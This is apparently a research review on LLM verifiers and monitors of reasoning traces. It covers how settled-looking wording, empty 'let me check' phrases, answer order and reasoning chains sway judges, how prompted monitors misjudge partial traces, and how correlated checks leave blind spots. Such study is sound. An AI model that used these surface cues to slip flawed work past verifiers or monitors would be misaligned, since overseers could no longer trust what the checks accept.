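Suppose two traces for the pens problem both contain the steps 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 6. One ends, "So maybe 6?" The other ends, "So the answer is 6. Check: 14 + 6 = 20. Yes, the answer is 6." The second trace shows apparent convergence, because it repeats its answer, completes a check and uses concluding language. But the check reuses the wrong total, so it can't reveal the error, and the two traces are equally wrong. The suspected bias is that a verifier accepts the second one more often:

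P(accept | wrong, looks settled) > P(accept | wrong, looks unsettled)

A comparison between a settled-looking trace and a less settled one is fair only if both contain the same error and reach the same final answer. Answer confirmation bias is different because it requires a final answer that is correct or matches a supplied one.

No published experiment appears to have varied only how settled a full or truncated trace looks. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it suggests that a verifier has good reason to consider convergence.

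### Correct traces converge more often

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, had the same model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. They call this agreement prefix consistency. They tested five open reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. The table shows four of the 20 combinations of model and problem set, including those with the largest gap (third row) and the smallest (last row).

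| Model and problems | Correct answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 (mathematics) | 75.6% | 15.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B, science olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

Correct answers reappeared more often in all 20 combinations. The team used only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and compared traces within each problem, so the gap can't come from answers to easy problems being both more stable and more often correct.

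Prefix consistency also had a higher AUC than prompting the generator to rate whether its answer was true in 17 of the 20 combinations. The AUC of prefix consistency ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, where 0.5 means that it ranks correct traces above wrong ones no better than chance.

Iwase and colleagues used this to improve majority voting, by giving more weight to answers that reappear. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, a share π of first attempts is right, and right and wrong answers reappear at rates r_C and r_W. With enough samples, the weighted vote picks the right answer if

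π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, or equivalently π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With the rates in the second row, π only has to exceed about 25%, compared with 50% for an ordinary vote. This is a simplification, because real problems have more than two possible answers. In the experiments, the weighted vote typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to come close to the best accuracy of ordinary voting.

Wrong answers can be stable too, as the 61.7% in the first row shows. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) studied factual questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. When four small models judged their own answers, their AUCs were 0.09 to 0.15 lower for these errors than for errors that varied between attempts. A method that relied on agreement between attempts did about as well as guessing, or worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about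 as many stable ones. A different model can help, however. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable one.

### The wording of a trace is a weaker cue

Measuring prefix consistency requires running the generator again. A verifier given a single trace has only the wording, which is a less reliable sign of correctness. A confident tone is still some evidence of correctness. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that hedges such as "might" and "could" were more common in incorrect reasoning, while "therefore" and "because" were more common in correct reasoning.

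An early conclusion can be a sign that a trace is wrong. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compares 105 pairs of traces on logic problems, each with a wrong trace by Llama3-8B and a correct one by Qwen3-14B. The wrong traces began to finalise their answers after 77.1% of their length, compared with 89.8% for the correct ones, and spent more of their text on repetitive checking. The two models' different styles probably explain part of this contrast. Within a single model family, the wrong traces were still more repetitive, but they were no longer shorter and no longer spent more of their text on checking.

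A wrong trace can also be internally consistent. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 67.1% of failed traces contained no false equation. The earlier pens trace would be one of these, since its equation, 4 + 3 = 7, is true. An automatic check of the equations flagged traces with a wrong plan even less often than it flagged correct traces. Such a trace can repeat its answer and confirm its arithmetic many times without exposing the mistake.

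### What the cue is worth

An invented example shows how far a verifier should rely on a trace looking settled. Suppose 60% of 1,000 traces are correct, and 80% of the correct traces and 50% of the wrong ones look settled.

| | Looks settled | Looks unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 600 correct traces | 480 | 120 |
| 400 wrong traces | 200 | 200 |

A settled trace is then correct 71% of the time (480 of 680), and an unsettled one 37.5% of the time. But a verifier that accepted every settled trace and rejected the rest would accept half of the wrong traces and reject a fifth of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 65%.

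A settled look, like a certified answer, should sway only doubtful verdicts. In this example, it multiplies the odds that a trace is correct by 80/50, or 1.6, which raises a 50% chance to 62% but a 10% chance only to 15%.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, tested a stopping rule based on convergence alone. They forced the generator to answer after each sentence of reasoning and stopped it once it had given the same answer a set number of times in a row. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

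| Problems | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped at a repeated answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual) | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 77% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

The rule did little harm on the easier questions but severe harm on the harder ones, probably because a model can repeat an early guess for several sentences before it has worked anything out. Researchers can identify the point after which the answer never changed only once the trace is finished. While the model is still writing, a repeated answer only suggests that it has reached that point. A verifier that treated repetition as proof would make the same mistake, though the rule itself isn't a verifier.

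### Judging an answer with and without its reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports the closest existing test. Ten models judged the same answers twice, once from the answer alone and once with the generator's reasoning included. The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, of which the generator, Qwen3-8B, answered 23.2% correctly. The published error figures are shares of all answers, so the table shows them as shares of the wrong answers and of the correct ones instead.

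| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers accepted, answer only | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

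The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning, and the increase was much larger than for correct answers. They therefore became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more lenient. The strongest judges became stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the true labels more often with the reasoning (84.0%, up from 75.8%), but mainly because most of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 81% to 74%. Even the strongest judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger generator, as did all the others.

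Some of this reasoning did look settled. Asked about a woman in a Green Day video, the generator wrote that it "believed" it knew her name and should make sure, then simply repeated the claim. The name was wrong, and Tu and colleagues use the trace to show how reasoning misleads weak judges. But the trace also included invented details about the woman, any of which could have persuaded a judge. The experiment measures the effect of seeing the whole trace, so it doesn't isolate the effect of apparent convergence.

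The team also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. False statements had a stronger effect. Judges therefore respond to how smoothly a trace reads, although irrelevant statements are a real defect in a trace and hesitation may not be.

Wording is also associated with missed errors in single steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that the altered steps OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted contained more procedural phrases, such as "substitute" and "just need", while those it caught contained more fractions, roots and other concrete expressions. The phrases themselves may not have caused the model to accept the steps, since a step with an explicit calculation is easier to check.

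### Predicting when a model will stop

A verifier that too readily judges a trace to be finished might also too readily judge it to be correct. In a 2026 test related to the first tendency, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 partial traces by Qwen3-32B and had it predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens.

The team labelled each prefix by resampling 50 continuations. A prefix was positive if at least 45 of them stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later, and negative if at least 45 ran past 200 tokens. They discarded the rest. Half of the test cases were positive, and the team balanced the two classes by length and problem so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by predicting that longer traces would end sooner.

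Even so, GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in 97% of cases with a yes-or-no prompt, and in 100% when the prompt also included a few labelled examples. If half the cases are negative, a monitor that answers "no" 3% of the time can identify at most 6% of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy can't exceed 53%. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 helped only a little. The prediction was still positive in 67% to 93% of cases, and the AUC was at best about 0.62.

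Probes of the generator's activations had AUCs above 0.90, even when trained on non-mathematical tasks and tested on mathematics. A classifier that used only word frequencies also did far better than GPT-5.2, so at least some of the signal was in the text. However, these classifiers had learned from many labelled traces, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most. The team tried several prompts but only one model, at medium reasoning effort.

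The choice of prefixes probably contributed to the bias. The team ended every test prefix just before the generator stated an answer, to find hard negatives that seem about to end. GPT-5.2 might answer "yes" much less often if the prefixes were cut at random points.

The test measures stopping, not correctness. In one trace, Qwen worked out that a problem about ice-cream flavours has the answer 16, then checked itself 13 times without changing it. A monitor that predicted an early stop would have been wrong about the stop, but the answer was right all along. The current answer can also differ from the final one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, although the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other.

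Monitors have been more cautious with other prompts, so GPT-5.2's near-constant "yes" is not a general property of prompted monitors. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash read partial traces and name the answer the generator had committed to, or reply "N/A" if it couldn't tell. On general-knowledge questions, probes could predict the final answer from early in the trace, well before the monitor did, partly because the generator hadn't yet written its answer down. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether truncated responses were sufficient, and compared its verdicts with those of a rule based on whether the answer was stable. GPT-4o was stricter than the rule in 8–12% of cases and more lenient in 5–8%.

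### Phrases that imitate reflection

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the better of two answers. Reasoning models tended to favour the later one. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came last and 60% when it came first. The team suspected that the models treated the earlier text as reasoning and the later answer as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models' preferences shifted further toward the second. They call this effect superficial reflection bias.

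The phrase contains no argument, so a careful judge should ignore it. The result makes it plausible that an empty "let me check" could sway a verifier, but doesn't show that it does. The phrase belongs to neither answer, and the judges were choosing between answers on the basis of human preferences, not looking for errors in a trace. "Wait" can also signal doubt as much as convergence.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies: a system prompt warning the judge about specific biases, five worked examples of unbiased judging, and a self-reflection prompt instructing the judge to look for bias in its own reasoning and correct it. They tested these on four other biases, including the position bias that the inserted phrase strengthens, but not on the phrase itself. The table gives the average accuracy of five judges for three of the four biases. In the bandwagon test, the prompt included a false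 claim that most people favoured the wrong answer. In the authority test, an expert was cited in support of a wrong answer.

| Remedy | Bandwagon (preferences) | Authority (chemistry) | Better answer first (preferences) | Better answer last (preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 39% | 70% | 74% |
| System prompt | 66% | 53% | 68% | 74% |
| Worked examples | 74% | 51% | 65% | 69% |
| Self-reflection | 57% | 55% | 69% | 78% |

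The remedies worked fairly well against false claims about what other people think. They did almost nothing to reduce position bias, and self-reflection widened the average gap between the two positions from four points to nine. A judge can easily recognise and discount a sentence about popular opinion, but the order of the answers isn't a statement it can reject. An empty phrase of reflection may be harder to discount than a claim about popular opinion but easier than answer order, so the large gains in the first two columns shouldn't be taken as estimates of how well the remedies would work against such phrases.

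### An experiment that would isolate the bias

A direct test would start with wrong traces whose first error human experts have located, and write several endings for each one. For the pens trace, every version would contain 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 6, followed by one of these endings:

| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The answer is 6. The problem was about pens and a $20 note. |
| Repeated answer | The answer is 6. Mara's change is $6, so the answer is 6. |
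| Empty check | The answer is 6. I have gone over the steps and they hold. |
| Confident tone | The answer is definitely 6. This clearly settles the problem. |
| Hesitant tone | The answer might be 6. This possibly settles the problem. |

The endings should be about the same length, since a longer trace may seem more thorough. The check has to contain no actual verification, because a real calculation could give the verifier legitimate evidence. Researchers could vary the tone as *Critical or Compliant?* does, by assigning hedged, neutral or confident wording at random, independently of whether the reasoning contains an error. The phrases that Lu and colleagues used to detect self-checking would help researchers find natural examples, but the list includes both "let me verify" and "that's wrong", and this experiment has to separate checking from doubt.

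Each wrong trace also needs a correct twin, with 4 × 3 = 12 and the answer 8, and the same set of endings. The verifier would judge every version in a separate conversation, with no reference answer. Two differences then matter:

effect on wrong traces = share accepted with a settled ending − share accepted with a neutral ending

effect on correct traces = the same difference for the correct twins

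If the verifier accepts more wrong traces with a settled ending than with a neutral one, the bias exists. If its acceptance of correct traces rises by about as much, the settled ending has mainly made it more lenient. If that rise is much smaller, the ending has also made wrong traces harder to tell from correct ones. Researchers could then look at the wrong traces whose error the verifier found under the neutral ending. If it accepts many of those with the settled ending, the ending is overriding evidence that the verifier already had.

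For truncated traces, researchers would cut every version before the final answer and keep only the signs of convergence that don't state that answer. They would then ask the verifier whether the steps so far are valid, not whether the generator will succeed.

Suppose the verifier accepts only the settled version in 20% of the wrong pairs and only the neutral version in 10%. The experiment would then need only about 230 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference at the 5% significance level.

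## What an imperfect verdict is worth in use

A verdict matters because of the action it triggers. A system may return an accepted trace, make the generator try again, or send a doubtful trace to a more expensive checker. The same error rate can be harmless in one of these uses and harmful in another.

### Checking the same trace more than once

The example verifier in the first section accepted 95% of 700 correct traces and 40% of 300 wrong ones, for a precision of 84.7%. Suppose a trace must pass two checks. If the checks err independently, about 632 correct traces (0.95² × 700) and 48 wrong ones (0.40² × 300) pass both, and precision rises to 92.9%. If the second check always repeats the first one's mistakes, the same 665 correct and 120 wrong traces pass, and precision stays at 84.7%.

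Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each trace its own probability of passing a check, α for a wrong trace and β for a correct one. After k checks that must all accept,

odds that the trace is correct = original odds × (average of βᵏ) / (average of αᵏ)

If every wrong trace has the same α, each check improves the odds by the same factor. If α varies, the wrong traces that pass the first check are mostly those with a high α, so later checks remove a smaller share of those that remain. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 traces. In the last column, the verifier accepts 100 of the wrong traces every time and each of the other 200 with a probability of 10%, so α still averages 40%.

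| Checks that must all accept | Correct traces accepted | Precision if all wrong traces are equally hard | Precision if 100 always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 665 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 632 | 92.9% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 600 | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 542 | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 419 | Over 99.9% | 80.7% |

Running more checks never removes those 100 traces, and each check rejects another 5% of the remaining correct traces. Two checks therefore work best, and five work worse than one.

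In Han's example, half the traces are correct, the verifier never rejects a correct one, and it accepts 30% of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong trace. Five checks give a precision (the share of passing traces that are correct) of 95.3%. Independent verdicts would give 99.8%, so the failure rate is 20 times higher than it would be under independence. When Han adds false alarms, in which the verifier rejects correct traces, precision peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62.3% with 20. Han suggests that false alarms merely slow the system down if it keeps generating traces until one passes. But they also lower precision, however many more traces the system generates.

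Two verdicts on each of a generator's wrong traces are enough to estimate the correlation. The size of the blind spot is much harder to measure because, with five verdicts per trace, an error that always passes looks almost the same as one that passes 97% of the time. Han has tested these estimates only on simulated data.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, which suggests that blind spots are common. Iyengar also states that a majority vote over several checks lowers precision exactly when it raises the acceptance rate on wrong traces by a larger factor than the rate on correct ones. Suppose half the wrong traces in the example pass 75% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A majority of three checks raises acceptance from 40% to 42.6% on wrong traces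 and from 95% to 99.3% on correct ones, so precision falls from 84.7% to 84.5%. With very many checks, it would fall to 82.4%. The real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on the science questions in GPQA.

Extra computation can catch more wrong solutions if it doesn't just repeat the same check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares repeated voting with a method that first proposes specific errors and then checks each proposal. Both used about 128,000 tokens per solution on a set of Putnam competition problems, and both were limited to rejecting 5% of correct solutions. Voting rejected 41.4% of the wrong solutions, while the proposal method rejected 86.2%, or 94.8% with a model trained to check the proposals.

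### Solving again instead of checking

If a system samples N solutions to a problem and returns a random one that the verifier accepted, Iyengar shows that

chance of a right answer = precision × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

where s is the share of solutions the verifier accepts. For a problem that the generator solves 70% of the time, the example verifier gives 66.5% with one sample and 83.9% with three, and never more than 84.7%. At least one of the three samples is right 97.3% of the time. More samples can't close this gap, because the limit is the verifier's precision, which is the generator's accuracy plus the "verifier gain" described earlier.

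The alternative is to skip verification and return the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal compute. For S solutions with V checks each, they count the cost as

C = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their trained verifiers had a λ of 2, so a solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 unchecked solutions. When they ignored this cost, the verifier seemed to match voting with a quarter of the solutions. When they counted it, voting won at lower budgets in every setting.

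| Model and problems | Verifier | Compute to match voting's best | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | Prompted | – | 256× | 2.5% |
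| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions for the small Llama model, and it makes sense to spend compute on checks only after such a plateau. Voting also doesn't work for proofs. Prompted verifiers improved results by 1.7% on 128 MATH problems and 2.5% on 64 GPQA problems, or about two problems at most. Hard problems benefited more, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH.

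For budgets past the crossover, Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best number of solutions grows with compute C as C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With 16 times the compute, a system should sample nearly five times as many solutions and check each about three times as often. These exponents come from one small model and don't hold everywhere. Iyengar adapted them as a fixed rule, which fell at least 2.5 points short of the best allocation in at least one setting, as did every other fixed rule in the comparison. Choosing the allocation from a small labelled pilot came within 0.8 points of the best.

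The crossover shifts when each check takes less compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) concludes that verifiers that output only a score are more practical at realistic compute budgets than verifiers that write out their checks. In tests on questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that having a strong verifier answer the question itself was sometimes more useful and took less compute than having it check answers. Verification was worth the compute in those tests only if voting still left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator and from a different model family.

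### When a flag is worth a retry

A flag can also make the generator try again. A retry may repair a wrong answer or damage a correct one. Suppose a verifier flags N traces, a share π of them are wrong, and the system replaces every flagged answer with a new attempt. If a retry repairs a wrong answer with probability R and damages a correct one with probability D, the number of right answers changes by

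Δ = N × [πR − (1 − π)D]

This is positive only if πR > (1 − π)D, which rearranges to the rule in *Detection Is Not Enough*:

π > D / (R + D)

If a retry corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones (R = 0.3, D = 0.1), retrying produces a net gain when more than 0.1/0.4, or 25%, of the retried traces are wrong. The example verifier flags 180 wrong traces and 35 correct ones, so the share of flagged traces that are wrong, π, is 84%. Retrying them adds 54 right answers and loses 3.5, a net gain of 50.5. Retrying all 1,000 traces would also add right answers overall, because 30% of the traces are wrong, but the net gain would be only 20.

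The rates measured in that study were much worse. Llama-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, answered 367 of 1,319 grade-school problems correctly. A detector flagged 540 traces, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. Retries repaired 58 of the 473 wrong traces (R = 12.3%) and damaged 50 of the 67 correct ones (D = 74.6%), so the break-even threshold was 85.9%. The detector was only slightly above that threshold, and the net gain of eight answers could easily be chance.

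Better detection would have helped only moderately. With the same number of retries and the same repair rate, a detector that never flagged a correct trace would have gained an estimated 66 answers. Doubling the repair rate would have gained the same number, and the repair rate had far more room to improve. It was low because only about 16% of the failed traces had a correct beginning to build on. Most contained no false equation, as an earlier section noted, and in about half of the rest the first step was already wrong. A retry was therefore usually a fresh attempt at a problem the model had just failed.

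The rule also explains why the same recheck can help on one task and hurt on another. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-4B check its own answers and change any that failed. Rechecking every answer is equivalent to flagging every one, so π is the share of first answers that were wrong. The repair and damage rates below follow from the published accuracies and the share of answers that went from right to wrong.

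| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | R | D | Threshold | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0% | 75.5% | 46% | 4% | 8% | 41% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% | 72.3% | 8% | 8% | 51% | 24% |

Many of the MATH-500 failures were attempts that ran out of tokens, so part of the benefit of rechecking came from letting the model finish. Doubling the token limit of the first attempt reached 76.0% with no recheck. A controller that rechecked only the attempts it judged recoverable reached 76.3% and halved the damage from rechecking, but the longer first attempt used 28% fewer tokens than the controller.

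### What learning theory guarantees

The rates in these calculations come from a particular set of traces. Researchers in learning theory study when such rates will hold for new traces. They call a verifier "sound" if it accepts no faulty trace and "complete" if it accepts every correct trace, or a stated share of them. A soundness error is a false acceptance, and a completeness error is a false alarm.

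Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start with a weak guarantee. A learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, using random traces with their first errors marked. With probability 1 − δ, the chosen verifier errs on at most a share ε of new traces from the same source if the number of training traces is at least

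(1/ε) × [ln|H| + ln(1/δ)]

About 370 training traces are enough to choose a verifier from a million candidates with 99% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%. This guarantee no longer holds if the source of the traces changes, and using the verifier can cause that change. If a generator keeps revising flagged steps until the verifier accepts them, its new traces no longer resemble the training data.

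Under a stronger guarantee, for most problems from the training distribution, the verifier accepts no faulty trace, however the generator produced it. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, the required number of examples still grows with the logarithm of |H|, the number of candidate verifiers. If each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, the required number can grow in proportion to |H|, so a million candidates could require hundreds of thousands of examples. Neither guarantee extends to new kinds of problem.

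*Verify to Amplify* drops the assumption about where problems and traces come from. The verifier judges them one after another, learns after each verdict whether it was right, and is allowed a fixed number of false acceptances. With a million candidates, a verifier that must be perfectly sound, meaning it is allowed no false acceptances, may make up to 999,999 mistakes, all of them false alarms. Allowing one false acceptance cuts the worst-case total to about 1,400 mistakes by the paper's bound, and allowing two cuts it to 181.

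A nearly sound verifier can greatly improve a weak generator by checking each step as it is written. A generator that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes a correct trace about 0.1% of the time. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries per step, it would succeed 99% of the time. With an imperfect verifier, soundness errors determine how often the system can return a wrong trace, while completeness errors mainly make it answer "I don't know" more often.

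These results apply to verifiers trained on labelled examples, under the assumption that one candidate is perfect. They don't cover an off-the-shelf model with a verification prompt. For such a verifier, benchmark error rates are at best evidence about similar traces, and retries can change the traces in the way Balcan and colleagues describe.

### Combining cheap and strong checks

A system can use a cheap check for the clear cases and save an expensive one, such as a human expert, for the rest. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, derive the best policy when the cheap check gives a well-calibrated probability w that the trace is correct. Suppose a false acceptance costs as much as ten strong checks and a false alarm as much as five. For each trace, the system compares three expected costs:

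accept: 10 × (1 − w)  reject: 5 × w  strong check: 1

The policy should accept a trace when the verifier's score w is above 0.9, reject it when w is below 0.2, and otherwise run the strong check. This saves money only if many scores are close to 0 or 1, which calibration doesn't guarantee. If 70% of traces are correct, a verifier that scores every trace 0.7 is calibrated, but the policy would send every trace to the strong check.

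In practice, scores may not be calibrated, so the algorithm adjusts both thresholds as it runs. It must also send a random sample of its confident decisions to the strong check, since otherwise the wrong traces it accepts would go undetected. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the strong verifier solved 44.2% of puzzles, using 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The combined policy solved 43.1% using 2.87, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest MATH problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, the policy reached 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

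The algorithm guarantees a limit on both error rates without assumptions about the problems, the generator or the weak check. But the limit is loose for short runs. After 1,000 wrong traces, with one in ten confident decisions sampled, the formula allows the false-acceptance rate to exceed its target by about 30 percentage points or more at 95% confidence. The observed rates were much lower and settled near their 15% target. The limit applies to the average over all traces, so errors could still be concentrated in one kind of problem. It also treats the strong check as always right.

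### Which errors hurt which uses

The table changes one property of the example verifier at a time. The second column shows the precision of the traces it accepts, which is what matters for selection. The last two columns show the net change in correct answers, out of 1,000, if the generator retries every flagged trace.

| Verifier | Precision | Retries with R = 0.3, D = 0.1 | Retries with R = 0.123, D = 0.746 |
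|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | +50.5 | −4.0 |
| Half as many false acceptances | 91.7% | +68.5 | +3.4 |
| No false alarms | 85.4% | +54.0 | +22.1 |
| Same d′, stricter threshold | 91.9% | +62.8 | −58.1 |

When a verifier is used to select answers, false acceptances are the main problem, and removing every false alarm raises precision by less than a point. When it is used to trigger retries, the more harmful error depends on how often a retry fixes a wrong answer and how often it breaks a correct one. If retries rarely break correct answers, false acceptances still do more harm, so a stricter verifier is better. If they often do, as in *Detection Is Not Enough*, false alarms do more harm, and retrying at the threshold that is best for selection makes the results much worse.

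A verifier's leniency toward its own model family does the most harm when the verifier is choosing among that family's solutions. A prompt that makes a verifier too strict does the most harm when every flagged answer is retried, even though it may be correct. Answer confirmation bias matters most when the user will rely on the steps as well as the answer.
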